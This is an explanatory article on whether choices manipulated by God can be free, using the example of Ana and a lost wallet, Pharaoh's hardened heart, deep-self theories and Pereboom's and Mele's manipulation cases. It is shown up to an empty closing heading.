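# Divine manipulation and free will on compatibilist and libertarian accounts

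## What would it mean for God to manipulate a choice?

Divine manipulation occurs when God brings about or steers a person's choice by acting on the person, the circumstances or the choice itself. In the philosophy of religion, the idea comes from the belief that God governs the world, including human decisions. It also appears in the philosophy of action, where writers since the 1980s have explored what free will requires by imagining neuroscientists, hypnotists and goddesses who control other people. In everyday speech "manipulation" implies wrongdoing, but philosophers can use the word neutrally because they disagree about whether a manipulated choice can be free.

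Suppose Ana finds a wallet on a park bench with two hundred euros and the owner's address inside. Nobody is watching, and she could use the money. She thinks it over and returns the wallet to its owner.

### Free choice and determinism

Ana deserves credit for this only if the choice was in some sense under her control. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), "free will" stands for "a significant kind of control over one's actions", and most writers on free will want to know which kind of control moral responsibility requires. A choice is free if the agent has that kind of control over it. The theologian Visala (2022) presents two common ideas of this control in *Free Will*. Ana controls her choice on the first if she could have chosen otherwise, and on the second if the choice has its source in her own will and reason.

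Two kinds of determinism seem to threaten this control. Natural determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. If it is true, someone who knew all the laws and the exact state of the world a century before Ana's birth could in principle work out that she would return the wallet. Theological determinism is the thesis that God's decrees settle everything that happens. A theologian can believe that God's providence extends to every event and still think that God merely foresees some events and lets them happen. To exclude that view, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Determinism* defines the thesis in terms of unconditional decrees, which rest on nothing outside God. On this definition, God decrees that Ana will return the wallet, and he does not base the decree on what she would do if left to herself. Neither thesis implies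 the other. A universe without a God could run on deterministic laws, and a God could decree every event in a world whose laws left a good deal to chance.

Compatibilism is the view that a choice can be both determined and free. Compatibilists disagree about what freedom requires. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes thought it required only that nothing outside a person prevent her from doing what she wants. Some recent compatibilists say the choice must express the agent's deep self, meaning the desires, values or commitments that she endorses. Some theologians think that God's decrees leave freedom intact but that natural determinism would destroy it.

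Libertarianism is the view that free choice is incompatible with determinism and that people sometimes choose freely. For a libertarian, Ana's sympathy for the owner may incline her to return the wallet, but neither that sympathy nor any other condition independent of her willing can guarantee that she does. Hard determinists agree that free choice and determinism are incompatible, but they accept determinism and conclude that nobody chooses freely.

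Libertarians usually allow that a choice settled by a person's character can still be free. Suppose Ana has returned so many lost things over the years that she can no longer bring herself to keep one. Her choice to return the next one may have derivative freedom, meaning that she formed the character that settles it through earlier free choices. As De Marco and Cyr point out in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), arguments about manipulation mostly concern direct freedom, so the usual question is whether the manipulated person controls this choice, leaving aside any freedom it may inherit from earlier ones.

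If some choices are undetermined, it is hard to see how God could plan a world around them. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, answered that God has middle knowledge: before creating, God knew what every possible free agent would do in every situation. Defenders often cite a story from the first book of Samuel. David, on the run from King Saul, asks God whether Saul will come to the town of Keilah and whether the townspeople will hand David over to him. God answers yes to both, but David leaves and neither happens. God had told him what would happen if he stayed.

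Molina placed God's knowledge of what people would freely do between his knowledge of necessary truths, which do not depend on his will, and his knowledge of the facts that result from his decision to create. A truth about what Ana would freely do is like a necessary truth in that God does not make it true, and like a fact of creation in that it could have been false. God therefore cannot bring it about that Ana would return the wallet if she found it on a given morning. He can only decide whether she finds it then. Robert Adams doubts that there are such truths for God to know, because nothing about Ana or her situation necessitates an undetermined choice, and if God never puts her in that situation, there is no actual choice for the supposed truth to correspond to.

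### Five parts God might play

God could have had a hand in Ana's decision in at least five ways.

(A) God creates Ana and leaves her alone. She grows up with ordinary human powers, and God neither arranges for her to find the wallet nor intervenes in her decision.

(B) God gives her a temperament that makes honesty likely. For example, she feels other people's losses keenly and has never been very interested in money. She could still keep the wallet, and on a bad day she might.

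(C) God places Ana where he knows she would freely return the wallet. He knows that she would return it if she found it on a quiet morning, but would keep it if she found it on the evening her rent was due, so he arranges for her to find it in the morning. Nothing determines her decision to return it.

(D) God sets the laws and the first state of the world so that together they determine that Ana will return the wallet to its owner. He does nothing after that. Natural causes operate for billions of years, ending with Ana's own deliberation, which leads her to return it.

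(E) God causes the decision directly. He brings about Ana's deciding to return the wallet, with no chain of natural causes in between.

This list is not a simple scale of rising control. In role B God has only good odds. In role C he can be certain of the result, as he can in D and E, but his certainty depends on a fact about Ana that he did not choose. If Ana would keep the wallet in any circumstances, a God restricted to role C could not get her to return it, whereas a God in role D or E could. A God with middle knowledge could hardly keep to role A, since whatever circumstances he created Ana in, he would know which decisions he was allowing.

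The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid would have treated roles D and E alike. He wrote that if another being causes a person's will to go one way, "either producing it immediately, or by means and instruments under his direction", then the decision is the act of that being, who deserves the praise or blame for it. A compatibilist will want to look more closely at the means and instruments, because in role D they include Ana's own reasoning about what to do. Hugh McCann, a recent philosopher of religion, defended role E by comparing God to a novelist, who does not make her characters do things but creates them doing them. If McCann is right, God can cause Ana's decision without doing anything *to* Ana.

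### Designing, altering and persuading

The timing of God's manipulation matters as well as the method. Original design fixes an agent's nature from the start of life, while mid-life manipulation changes a person who already exists. De Marco and Cyr illustrate the difference with two stories by the philosopher Alfred Mele. In one, a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. Because she knows the laws and present state of her deterministic universe, she can assemble a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. In Mele's fuller telling, Ernie is sane and self-controlled, and he acts on his own considered judgment. In the other story, a team of psychologists erases the values of Sally, one of the kindest people alive, while she sleeps, and installs those of a contented murderer. She wakes with a desire to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises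 her, but on reflection she finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and she kills him that afternoon.

The psychologists overwrote a character Sally already had, whereas Ernie's only character is the one that developed from Diana's zygote. Some accounts of freedom treat the two cases differently for this reason. Role D is original design on the scale of a universe. Role B could be either original design or overwriting. God might give Ana her honest temperament at conception, or he might change her overnight after she has been stealing wallets for twenty years.

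Both kinds of manipulation differ from giving someone reasons. Visala (2022), in *How Might Experimental Philosophy and Ethics Help to Solve the Problem of Divine Manipulation?*, places manipulation, as people ordinarily understand it, between persuasion and coercion. Persuasion uses arguments and coercion uses force or threats, but both rely on the other person's ability to think. A manipulator tends to bypass that ability, usually without the victim noticing, though Visala mentions the objection that some manipulation, such as a veiled threat, works only if the victim notices. The neutral sense of the word is wider, since it also covers role D, in which God neither deceives Ana nor weakens her judgment.

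In the Hebrew scriptures God deals with people largely by commanding, promising, warning and pleading, which would make little sense as ways of treating automata. If God tells Ana that theft is wrong, or lets her see the owner searching the park in tears, she still has to weigh it. But the line between persuasion and manipulation is not perfectly sharp. Shatz (1997), in *Freedom, Repentance and Hardening of the Hearts*, counts the biblical threats of dire punishment as a form of coercion. And a God with middle knowledge could tell Ana whichever truth he knew would move her, so that he would be persuading her and playing role C at the same time.

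### Pharaoh's heart

The Bible contains a much older case of the same sort as Diana and the psychologists. In Exodus, Moses asks the king of Egypt to release the enslaved Israelites. Pharaoh refuses, and he keeps refusing through most of the ten plagues God sends. Some verses attribute this to Pharaoh and others to God. *Taking Control of the Story* (Frankel 2016) lists the places where one common verb for the hardening of Pharaoh's heart occurs. After the plagues of blood and lice, his heart hardens with no mention of God as the cause. God hardens it after the boils. It hardens again without mention of God after the hail, and God hardens it after the locusts and the darkness. Once Pharaoh has finally let the Israelites go, God hardens his heart yet again, and he pursues them into the sea. God says he wants to multiply his signs in Egypt, so that Egyptians and Israelites alike will know who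 he is.

McAffee (2010), in *The Heart of Pharaoh in Exodus 4–15*, finds it too simple to say, as a popular summary does, that Pharaoh hardens his own heart during the first five plagues and God hardens it during the last five. God announces what he will do to Pharaoh before the first plague, and in several early verses the subject of the verb is Pharaoh's heart, so the verse describes its condition without stating the cause. Translators also tend to use "harden" for three Hebrew roots, whose basic senses are being strong, being heavy and being hard. Moses uses the most common one elsewhere to tell the Israelites to be strong and courageous. On McAffee's reading, God strengthens a king who is already defiant and so makes him more resistant.

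Frankel conjectures that the mixture comes from several writers working on the text. In the oldest layer, Pharaoh's stubbornness surprises God. In the next, God knows about it beforehand and relies on it. In the latest, God causes it. McAffee prefers to interpret the text in its final form. If Frankel is right, ancient editors had already changed God's role from something like A to something nearer to C, and then to outright causation, apparently because they would not leave the course of Israel's sacred history to Pharaoh.

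Shatz compares two medieval Jewish philosophers who disagreed about what the hardening did to Pharaoh's freedom. Moses Maimonides, in the twelfth century, held that it took away his free will as punishment for wrongs he had already freely done. Joseph Albo, writing some two centuries later, held that it restored his freedom. In Albo's view, the plagues were frightening Pharaoh into submission, and releasing the slaves out of terror would have been compelled, not true repentance. God therefore strengthened his heart against the fear so that he could choose either way, and he chose to keep the slaves. The Hebrew verb for strengthening fits this reading fairly well. The reading is harder to reconcile with God's telling Moses in advance that he will harden Pharaoh and that Pharaoh will not listen. Albo's Pharaoh could have both options open only if God knew which one he would freely take once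 strengthened, and that is close to role C.

Visala also constructs a version of the story in which God never touches Pharaoh's mind. Instead, God arranges history, Pharaoh's character and his surroundings so that Pharaoh can only respond with anger and refusal, which makes this a case of role D. For both versions, Visala asks whether Pharaoh is excused, whether God was justified in manipulating him, and whether God keeps the moral standing to blame him afterwards. These questions can have different answers. For example, the hardening might excuse Pharaoh even if God had an excellent reason for it, or Pharaoh might be fully to blame even though God lacks the standing to blame him. Ana's case is the positive counterpart, since she does something good. Shatz uses the word "betterment" for cases where God improves a human will, as when God promises in the book of Ezekiel to replace his people's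 heart of stone with a new one. Few people would want to excuse Ana, but if God gave her the decision, one may ask how much credit she deserves.

### The problem of evil

The question matters for the problem of evil, which is how an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good God could coexist with the evil in the world. Many theists respond to moral evil, which comes from agents' wrong choices rather than from natural causes such as disease, with the free will defence. This is the argument that God and evil can coexist because God may be unable to have free creatures without some wrongdoing. J. L. Mackie objected in 1955 that an all-powerful God ought to have been able to create free creatures who never did wrong. If a choice that God controls can be free, he could have guaranteed this by settling everyone's choices as he settles Ana's in role D or E. Many philosophers have therefore thought,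 as Turner (2013) observes in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defense*, that the defence works only if compatibilism is false. If a controlled choice cannot be free, a God who wants free creatures has to leave some of their choices to them. He must then either accept the risk that they will choose wrongly, as in roles A and B, or work around whatever he knows they would freely do, as in role C.

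## Does a deep-self account count a choice designed by God as free?

Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and Susan Wolf developed the main deep-self theories in papers from 1971 to 1987. They disagree about what a deep self consists of, and so about how much God could do to Ana while leaving her choice free.

### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, begins from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Wanting to smoke is a first-order desire, because its object is an action. Wanting to be rid of the urge to smoke is a second-order desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act her will. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts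 and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but does not want the craving to move him to take any.

He then describes three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, but always loses. The wanton addict may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but like an animal or a very young child, he has no view about which of his desires should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

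None of these men has a free will in Frankfurt's sense, because none can have whichever will he wants. But Frankfurt separates having a free will from acting freely. A person acts freely if she does what she wants to do, does it because she wants to, and is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by. The willing addict acts freely, since his craving moves him partly because he wants it to. He may therefore be responsible for taking the drug even though he could not have refused it. For Frankfurt, then, moral responsibility depends on acting freely and does not require the ability to have had a different will.

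### Three things God might do to Ana

Suppose God gives Ana an irresistible craving for other people's money and changes nothing else about her. She finds the wallet, is ashamed of her craving, and sets off for the owner's address, but ends up keeping the two hundred euros. The desire to keep the money is her will, since it moves her, but her second-order volition is to be moved by the desire to return it. Because her will conflicts with this volition, she keeps the money unfreely, as the unwilling addict takes his drug. If God instead gave a contented thief a compulsion to return lost property, she would return the wallet just as unfreely and would deserve no credit.

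The verdict would be the same if the craving had not come from God. August Gorman, who defends deep-self theories in *Demystifying the Deep Self View*, quotes people who describe their own behaviour as the work of another being. One writer with Tourette's syndrome named it Misty and thought of it as a parasite. A blogger with misophonia, a condition in which harmless repetitive sounds provoke rage, compared her outbursts to being possessed. Gorman thinks that philosophers dismiss such reports too quickly. No other being is involved, but the person is right to feel that her agency is not playing its usual part. In Ana's case another being really did cause the craving. Even so, a deep-self theory counts her as unfree because she disowns the craving, just as it would if a brain injury had caused it.

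Suppose next that God implants both the craving and Ana's endorsement of it. She now wants to be moved by money in this way, and she keeps the wallet contentedly. Her will is the will she wants, so she meets Frankfurt's conditions, provided that her endorsement helps to bring the action about. She would not meet them if the craving caused the action by itself and God merely added a feeling of approval. Gorman makes the same point with the example of someone who is very glad that she is moved to breathe, but whose gladness does not make her responsible for breathing. If Ana's endorsement does help to cause the action, she is like the willing addict, and she keeps the wallet freely even though she could not have returned it.

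Finally, suppose God designs Ana's whole character from the start of her life. He can give her ordinary desires that she can resist, and a habit of thinking about which of them she wants to act on. She grows up caring about other people's losses, wants that concern to guide her, and returns the wallet because of it. None of her motives is alien to her, so she acts freely. She may even have a free will in Frankfurt's fuller sense, if she would have had a different will had she wanted one. Frankfurt thinks it is coherent that forces beyond people's control settle who has a free will.

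Frankfurt later made the conditions more demanding, because second-order desires can also conflict. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he treats identifying with a desire as deciding to embrace it, though according to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare he leaves the notion of such a decision largely unanalysed. A wholehearted person has no unresolved conflict about which desires to embrace. If Ana still half wishes to be honest, one implanted endorsement of the craving will leave her divided, so God would also have to subdue that wish. He has to change more of her former self to make her stand more completely behind the craving.

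On this theory, Pharaoh's refusal to release the Israelites may have been free or unfree. After the plague of locusts, he admits that he has sinned and begs for relief, and God then hardens his heart. He refused unfreely if he had truly resolved to give in and the hardening overpowered his resolve, but freely if the hardening restored a defiance he was glad to feel, regardless of who restored it.

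### Frankfurt accepts the result

Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In his reply to John Martin Fischer (2002), which Cyr (2018) quotes at length in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Frankfurt considers a manipulator who gives someone an entirely new character. That person, he writes, "is then morally responsible for the choices and the conduct" to which it leads. He argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and sometimes change us radically, without making us any less responsible, and that it doesn't matter whether natural forces or somebody's deliberate design did the shaping. Frankfurt was writing about human manipulators, but his argument applies equally to God.

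Even if the manipulated person is responsible, the manipulator can be too. In 1971 Frankfurt distinguished between being fully responsible and being solely responsible. If two people, unaware of each other, flick separate switches for the same lamp at the same moment, each is fully but not solely responsible for the light going on. He thought the same could hold of a willing addict and whoever deliberately made him one. The comparison is loose, since the two people at the switches act side by side, whereas the manipulator acts through the addict's own choice. But if Frankfurt is right about the addict, then a God who designs Ana as a contented thief is fully responsible for the theft, and so is she. God might still have a good reason for designing her that way, but he could not pass his responsibility on to her.

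### Watson's valuing self

Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that Frankfurt had not explained why second-order volitions should count as more truly a person's own than her other desires. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, Watson argued, and someone could be as indifferent to which of her second-order desires prevails as the wanton addict is to which of his cravings prevails. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection, replying that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this reply arbitrary. He argued that if commitment is what counts, the hierarchy is unnecessary, because people mostly commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires.

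Watson bases the deep self on values instead. In his example, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. She sees nothing good in drowning the child, not even some small value that other considerations outweigh. Her values are the principles and ends she would say, in a cool and honest moment, define a good and defensible life. Her choice is free when these values move her to act, and unfree when some other motive defeats them. Watson adds that determinism has nothing to do with what makes a kleptomaniac compulsive, since the urges to steal might well arise at random.

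Ana's disowned craving makes her unfree on this theory too. But implanting an endorsement would be harder, because God would have to change what she thinks worth doing, not just give her a second-order desire. Watson notes that some desires colour a person's judgement only while they last, so that she regrets them before and after. Upbringing can also leave someone with an aversion to something, such as divorce, long after she has stopped seeing any reason for it. An approval of theft would not be one of Ana's values if it came and went with the craving, or if it persisted though she saw no reason for it.

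If God changed her values, or gave her those values at birth, her choice would express her own standpoint. She also could not step outside all her values to protest what God had done. Watson holds that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others she keeps, and that someone who rejected them all would have no standpoint left.

### The objection from manufactured endorsement

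If God can implant Ana's endorsements and values, they do not seem to guarantee that her choices are her own. Michael Slote pressed a version of this objection against Frankfurt in 1980. Watson raised it again in his introduction to the anthology *Free Will* (1982), with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as his example. The novel's citizens are conditioned to be content with their lot, so they might well have second-order volitions that their desires satisfy. In a footnote, Watson concedes that the objection applies equally to his own theory.

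Cyr states the objection through one of Mele's stories, similar to the one about Sally. Beth was selfish, petty and somewhat cruel at school, and she worked for years to become the exceptionally sweet person she now is. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals as a boy, but it sometimes made him feel guilty, so he trained himself out of his scruples. One night psychologists replace Beth's values with Chuck's, and she wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. Like Sally, she endorses the desire on reflection and acts on it. On Frankfurt's theory, Beth acts as freely as Chuck would. But Chuck developed these values himself, whereas the psychologists gave them to Beth after she had spent years becoming kind. Many readers judge that she is not free, and philosophers such as Mele infer that a person's freedom depends partly on how she came to be as she is.

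To solve this problem, Watson suggested in 1982 that free will also includes the ability to assess one's values by relevant standards of practical thought and to change them as a result. Brainwashing is disturbing, on this view, because it damages that ability. So God might install new values in Ana without making her unfree, provided he left her able to assess and change them. Watson admitted that nobody could draw a clear line between indoctrination and other ways of acquiring values without a better account of practical reason. The line is hard to draw in Beth's case because she does reflect on her desire to kill, but now does so by Chuck's standards.

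One might object that Beth's new values are not really part of her. Gorman separates two ideas of the deep self that this objection confuses. On the first, the deep self is a person's authentic core, which may include repressed longings. On the second, it consists of whichever states have the authority to speak for her when she acts, and only this idea bears on responsibility. In Gorman's analysis, a motive is internal to a person if she approves of it at least to some degree. A motive she wholly rejects belongs to her circumstances, as an itch does when someone has offered to give a hundred dollars to famine relief if she does not scratch it. These definitions make the phrase "deep self" much clearer, but they do not answer the objection, because God could cause the approval as well.

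Another of Gorman's arguments for deep-self theories may even help the objector. Gorman holds that nothing can excuse a person unless it helps to explain why she acted. This is a good reason to ignore a bystander who would have forced Ana to steal if she had hesitated, but who did nothing. But the psychologists do help to explain why Beth killed George, and God helps to explain what Ana does in all three cases above. The principle therefore leaves open whether past manipulation can excuse someone.

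### Nobody chooses the self they start with

Cyr's reply to the objection draws on Greg Egan's science-fiction story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". A boy named Mark is almost always happy because a brain tumour raises the level of a natural opiate in his brain. Doctors remove the tumour, but neurological damage leaves him unable to enjoy anything for nearly two decades. A researcher then repairs the damage with an artificial network modelled on the brains of four thousand dead men. At first he loves every piece of music and finds every face beautiful, so she gives him software to set his own preferences. He makes himself crave fruit and later fall in love with Julia, a customer in the bookshop where he works, but she leaves him because she does not want a relationship with four thousand dead men.

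Mark worries that he never really chose Julia. By the end of the story he has decided that his parents and millions of ancestors were in his head already, and that everyone has to "carve a life out of the same legacy". Cyr turns this thought into an argument. Anyone who ever acts freely has a first free act. Before it, she had performed no free act that could have shaped her character, so her first free act comes from a character she did not control. If anyone is free, acting from a character one did not control cannot be enough to make one unfree, and Beth's lack of control over her new character does not by itself show that she lacks freedom.

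On Cyr's account, control comes in degrees. A novice at tennis has some control over where her serve lands, and an expert has much more. Beth has less control than most adults over what she is like, and so less control over what she does, but she still has enough to count as free. She can gain more by examining her new character and reshaping it, as ordinary people do from childhood onwards.

One might reply that Mark knows where his preferences came from, whereas victims of covert manipulation do not. Cyr answers that hardly anyone can trace the origins of their own values, so requiring this knowledge would make almost everybody unfree. A sceptic might conclude instead that if we are like Beth, none of us is free. Cyr answers that the sceptic requires an earlier self to have controlled one's present self, a still earlier self to have controlled that one, and so on into an infinite past.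 No being that began to exist could meet this requirement, and Cyr takes that as a reason to reject it.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it does not fully defend Frankfurt's view of Beth, because something else may be wrong with what happened to her. Unlike a child's first character, Beth's new character replaces one that she had built by her own efforts. Someone could accept everything Cyr says about first free acts and still hold that overwriting such a character makes a person unfree, at least until she has had time to remake herself. Mark's case does not help much here, because he chose to have the operation and sets many of his preferences himself, which gives him more control over his desires than most people have.

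If God implants a craving and its endorsement in Ana as an adult, after years of honesty, he does to her what the psychologists did to Beth. But if he designs her character from the start, she is like everyone else in not having chosen what she began with. Cyr's argument is therefore most persuasive for original design, which is what believers usually have in mind when they say that God made them as they are. It does not settle whether it matters that someone planned Ana's starting character, which is the question the four-case and zygote arguments raise. And if God has also settled how Ana will later reshape herself, anyone who thinks that her early choices really belong to God will think the same of her revisions.

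### Wolf's sane deep self

Wolf agrees that nobody can create her own self, but she thinks a more modest requirement can replace this seemingly impossible one. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), she proposes that the deep self must be sane. By "sane" she means able to know the truth both about ordinary facts and about right and wrong. On her account, a person acts freely if her desires govern her action, her deep self governs those desires, and her deep self is sane.

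Wolf's main example is JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator. JoJo absorbs his father's values, grows up to have people imprisoned or tortured on a whim, and approves of his conduct when he reflects on it. Frankfurt and Watson both seem bound to say that he acts freely. *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, a recent defence of deep-self theories, presents JoJo as a false positive, someone whom the standard versions wrongly imply to be responsible. Wolf thinks he is not responsible because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. She thinks the same inability partly excuses people such as the slaveholders of the 1850s, whose societies encouraged their wrongdoing. However, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, report data on ordinary judgements about JoJo that do not seem to support her.

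On this theory, Ana's freedom depends on what God leaves her able to understand. If she endorses her implanted craving but can still see that the money belongs to someone else and that taking it is wrong, her choice to keep it may be free. If God has removed that ability, she is in JoJo's position. Beth probably is too, since after the operation she believes that morality is a system designed by and for weaklings. Wolf can excuse Beth because of what she can no longer see, without appealing to what the psychologists did. If they had given Chuck the kind and clear-sighted character that Beth used to have, Wolf would have no such reason to call him unfree.

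### Wolf's asymmetry

Wolf had already treated good and bad actions differently in her 1980 paper *Asymmetrical Freedom*. The Diversity Reading List sums up her position as "To be free is to be determined by the Good." On her view, someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free even if she is determined to do it, but someone who does wrong is free only if she could have done otherwise.

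Both halves follow from Wolf's requirement that a responsible person be able to do the right thing for the right reasons. A person who sees a drowning child and cannot bring herself to walk away has this ability, since she is using it. She does not also need the power to walk away to deserve praise. A thief whose psychology made it impossible for him to act on the reasons against stealing lacked this ability, so he is not blameworthy.

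Wolf's "Asymmetrical Freedom" (1980) and "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility" (1987) may give different answers about a determined wrongdoer who understands what he is doing. Suppose God designs Ana so that she knows theft is wrong, cares more about money, and is certain to keep a wallet she finds. She is sane in the sense of the later paper, so she appears to act freely. By the standard of the earlier paper, she does not, because she could not have done otherwise. The two papers agree about designed goodness. If God instead gives Ana the ability to see that the owner will miss the money, and she returns it for that reason, she is free and deserves credit, even though God guaranteed that she would return it.

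Turner points out that on a theory like Frankfurt's, God could make a world of only good, free people by creating people who are determined to act rightly and whose higher-order desires fit their lower-order ones. But God could meet Frankfurt's conditions just as easily with a world of thieves who are content with their desire to steal. By Wolf's 1980 standard, a God who determined everyone's choices could create free people who do right but not free people who do wrong, since anyone he determined to do wrong would have an excuse. A theological determinist who accepted this standard could no longer blame human beings for the evil in the world. They could still praise the people in Ezekiel whose hearts of stone God replaces, but they would have to excuse Pharaoh if the hardening of his heart left him unable to act on the reasons for letting the Israelites go.

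Wolf's theory limits how God could design a free choice. For Ana's choice to return the wallet to be free, she has to make it because she understands why she should. If God merely installed a compulsion to return things to their owners, she would also hand a knife back to a man who had just threatened to kill his wife with it. God would have to give her a grasp of moral reasons and make sure that she acted on it. She might still make an honest mistake, such as returning the wallet to a thief who had stolen the owner's identity card, and so cause harm without doing wrong.

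According to *Freedom and Reason*, a critical essay on Wolf's work, Wolf asks why anyone would want to be able to act for reasons other than truth and goodness. If there is no good answer, a God who withheld that ability from Ana would have deprived her of nothing. Watson says that God, as theists traditionally conceive him, is the only completely free agent, because his motives never depart from his judgement of what is good. If God is completely free without being able to do wrong, it is hard to see why human freedom should require that ability. A libertarian can reply that nobody gave God his goodness, whereas Ana got hers from someone else, and that a free agent must be the ultimate source of what she does. Wolf denies that freedom requires this. Her reason, much like Cyr's, is that no human being has ever been the ultimate source of herself.

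## Is a person designed by God any different from one determined by nature?

If a free agent must be the ultimate source of what she does, determinism rules out free choice. Wolf and other compatibilists reject that requirement, so a libertarian who wants to change their minds needs an argument that does not assume it. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, thinks that stories about manipulators provide the only serious argument of this kind, at least for philosophers who no longer believe that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise. Many of them gave up that belief because of an example Frankfurt published in 1969, in which Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, unaware that Black was ready to make him shoot if he wavered. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems responsible for it. Anyone who accepts this will think the dispute over determinism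 is mostly about whether a determined person can be the source of her own actions in the right way. McKenna is a compatibilist, so he has no motive to exaggerate the importance of manipulators.

### The manipulation argument

Cyr, in *Natural Compatibilists Should Be Theological Compatibilists*, reduces the many versions of the argument to three lines:

1. The manipulated agent is not morally responsible for what he does.
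2. No difference relevant to responsibility separates him from an ordinary person in a world where natural determinism is true.
3. So ordinary people in such a world are not morally responsible for anything they do.

Philosophers support the claim that a manipulated agent is not responsible by telling a story and relying on the reader's reaction to it. The agent in the story has to meet compatibilists' conditions for free choice. Otherwise, compatibilists could agree that he is unfree and attribute this to a defect that ordinary people don't have. To argue that he does not differ in any relevant way from a determined person, philosophers usually challenge their opponents to find a difference. Whatever seems to excuse the manipulated agent, such as never having chosen his first desires, seems true of every determined person as well.

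Richard Taylor described an early manipulation case in 1963. A physiologist wires a man to an instrument that can give him any volition at the press of a button. The physiologist puts a rifle in the man's hands and presses the button that makes him will to squeeze his finger, and the man kills a passerby. Nothing prevents the man from doing what he wants, which is all that Hobbes thought freedom required, but Taylor called him a perfect puppet. The story counts against Hobbes's theory but not against more demanding ones. Frankfurt could reply that the man has no view about whether he should act on the volition, and Wolf could add that the man's grasp of right and wrong plays no part in the shooting.

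### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone deserves blame in the sense that matters here, wrote a story meant to satisfy several compatibilist theories at once. In each of its four cases, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. He does not act out of character or from an irresistible desire. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, he would respond to some reasons against killing her, and he can regulate his conduct by moral reasons. Only the origin of his egoistic reasoning differs between the cases. The cases in the 2014 version are as follows.

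In Case 1, just before Plum starts to think about his situation, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have killed her without their intervention.

In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason in a way that is often, but not always, egoistic. This ensures that he will kill White.

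In Case 3, there are no neuroscientists. The community Plum grew up in trained him to reason in exactly this way, and the training ensures that he will kill White.

In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary man in a world where natural determinism is true. The past and the laws of nature ensure that he reasons just as egoistically and kills White.

In Pereboom's more extreme 2001 version of Case 1, the neuroscientists produced every one of Plum's mental states from moment to moment, and critics objected that such a man hardly acts at all. In the newer version, the button strengthens a disposition Plum already has, and his own reasoning then leads to his decision.

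Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and he argues that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next. In Case 2 more time passes between the neuroscientists' work and the murder, in Case 3 the causes are less strange, and in Case 4 they are the kind that act on everybody. Pereboom infers that Plum is excused in the first three cases because his action results from a deterministic process that began with factors beyond his control, and that he is excused in Case 4 for the same reason. Pereboom compares his method to Spinoza's. Spinoza thought that people believe they are free because they know what they want but not what causes them to want it, and the neuroscientists make such a cause visible.

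All four cases involve only nature and human beings, but Furlong (2019), in *Divine Determinism and Free Will*, proposes a variant in which the last case involves divine determinism. A compatibilist who thinks that Plum is excused only because somebody else intended the murder can say that nobody else intends it in Case 4, but not if God decrees it. A theological determinist would instead have to say that God differs from human manipulators in a way that matters, as McCann did when he compared God to a novelist who creates her characters acting rather than acting on them.

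### Diana, and a God who disappears

In Mele's story, the goddess Diana manipulates Ernie only by assembling the zygote he develops from. According to the zygote argument, Ernie is not responsible for the action she designed him to perform, and he does not differ relevantly from a man in the same deterministic universe whose zygote formed in the usual way. So that man is not responsible either.

Mele does not endorse this conclusion. He is sure that Sally, whose values the psychologists replaced overnight, is not responsible for killing her neighbour, but he is undecided about Ernie. It is reasonable to treat the two cases differently, because Sally lost her character in a way that would horrify her friends, whereas Ernie lost nothing and nobody who knew him could tell that a goddess had been involved. McKenna thinks compatibilists can say confidently that Ernie is responsible, because his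 life after conception is so ordinary, but should be more cautious about Plum in Case 1.

Mele also considers a version in which Diana is insane and so not responsible for anything. He thinks readers will react to Ernie as they did before. If he is right, they are not excusing Ernie merely because they have found someone else to blame. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio is less sure that the reaction stays the same.

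According to Cyr, the libertarian philosopher of religion Katherin Rogers imagines several universes in which God determines you to commit a murder, with God less directly involved in each one than in the one before. In the last, God arranges everything and then disappears, leaving the chain of causes to unfold. Rogers compares that universe with a deterministic one that never had a God. She finds it hard to see how it could matter whether someone or something did "the making", and concludes that if an agent under divine control is not responsible, neither is an agent whose choices come from a deterministic universe.

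The same comparison applies to role D, where God settles Ana's decision through the laws and first state of the world. If those laws and that first state had existed for no reason, every event in Ana's life would be the same, including her pity for the owner and her thoughts on the park bench. If the decision was not really hers in the universe God designed, it is difficult to say what makes it hers in the undesigned one. A traditional theist might object to Rogers's last universe because the world could not continue for a moment without God. But that would mean God is more involved in what Ana does, which would hardly make her more responsible.

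### The hard-line reply

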